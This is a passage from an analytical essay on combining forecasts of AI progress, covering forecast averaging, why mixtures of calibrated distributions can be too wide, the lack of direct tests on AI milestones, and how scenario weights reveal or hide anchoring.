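Clemen (1989) reviewed the wider literature in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones. The simplest method is equal weighting. Equal weights on Lifland's three curves would move the median wait for a superhuman coder from 57 months to 75, mostly because the slowing curve's weight would rise from 10% to 33%. Equal weights also depend on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

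Averaging forecasts helps most when their errors are in opposite directions. If one forecaster predicts 40, another predicts 60, and the answer is 52, their average beats both. If the answer is 90, any weighted average of the two is worse than the forecast of 60. AI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 often resembled the second case, with outcomes at or above the faster of the available trends. A mixture of distributions can do better than an average of point forecasts, but only if at least one component extends far enough to cover the outcome.

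Statisticians have found that mixing calibrated forecasts can also make the intervals too wide. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first part, the other knows the second, and both give calibrated forecasts. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has an average variance of 1.5, but the error of its mean has a variance of only 0.5, so its 80% intervals contain the outcome about 96% of the time. Mixing counts the forecasters' disagreement as extra uncertainty, even though they disagree because each knows a part that the other doesn't.

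*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) recounts Hora's 2004 finding that mixtures of calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that, under suitable conditions, such mixtures are too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this result to forecasts of when a weather event will happen, which have the same form as forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone.

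The proof applies to mixtures of forecasts from different people or methods, such as the AI Futures Project's combination of time horizon, coding uplift and revenue, but not to mixtures of growth regimes. Each component of a regime mixture is a forecast that assumes one regime is true, so if the weights and components are right, the laws of probability guarantee that the mixture has the right spread.

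Gneiting and Ranjan acknowledge in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that the forecasts people combine are hardly ever ideal. Forecasters' intervals tend to be too narrow, and mixing helps by widening them. But according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a mixture of overconfident experts can stay overconfident if the experts are too similar. That is the more likely danger for AI forecasts, which draw on the same few benchmarks and often on the same company's data.

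The *beta-transformed linear pool* is one way to correct the mixture's width. It passes the mixture's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve. This has worked for daily temperatures and stock returns, where forecasters can use past results to fit the curve, but forecasters of AI milestones don't have hundreds of past outcomes to learn from.

### No direct test on AI

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of forecasts that weight several growth scenarios on AI questions. Such a test would compare these forecasts with both a no-change forecast and one that extends a single trend, over many questions and more than one period.

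The closest studies test curves one at a time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) checks several forecasting methods against past results on six benchmarks, then uses the best method to forecast scores on three others, including SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. Its simplest methods fit an S-curve that relates the best models' benchmark scores to a single input. Epoch AI's test of eight curves also scored each one separately. Both studies can help a forecaster choose a curve, but neither shows whether a weighted mix of curves would have done better.

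Ge and colleagues write that in long-range extrapolation "external forecasts cannot in general be validated". Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 today. A researcher could assign weights using only data available in 2022 and score the results, but knowing that progress sped up in 2024 could influence the weights she chooses. Weights published in advance are more trustworthy evidence, but those in the AI 2027 forecast are only 20 months old.

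*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would reveal bad inputs quickly, but they would be less useful for setting scenario weights because the three curves differ so little after a year. They might not settle long-range disagreements either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on catastrophic risks by 2100.

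### Errors that return through the weights

Critics can object that a mixture only moves both errors into the scenario weights. A forecaster who anchors on the present will give acceleration a low weight, and one who extrapolates the trend will give slowdown and plateau almost none.

The three-curve example shows that a small weight changes a forecast little. A forecaster who gives acceleration a 5% weight has considered it, but her probability of a superhuman coder within 36 months rises only from 7% to 9%.

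Giving a scenario a large weight isn't enough to protect forecasters either. Lifland gave about 90% to superexponential growth, but METR's estimate for Anthropic still surprised the AI Futures Project in November 2026.

Defenders of mixtures reply that explicit weights at least make the errors visible. The 2022 tournament gives some support for this, because the same superforecasters gave both a direct estimate of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070 and forecasts of spending. The direct estimate can't be broken into parts, so it is much harder to criticise than the spending forecasts. Hadshar traced most of the superforecasters' disagreement with Epoch AI to two inputs and quoted the reasons behind them, and readers can now compare those reasons with what companies have spent.

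Todd's experience also supports the reply. He identified his mistake as forecasting halfway between two trends, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected it at the end of 2025. To do that, he needed only a clear idea of which trends he was choosing between, not a formal mixture.

Published numbers also allow a simple check for anchoring. A forecaster who anchors adjusts too little to new evidence, so she will keep revising in the same direction. Lifland's median moved later between April and December 2025, then earlier in each of the three revisions of 2026. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of anchoring, though a fourth and fifth would make it stronger.
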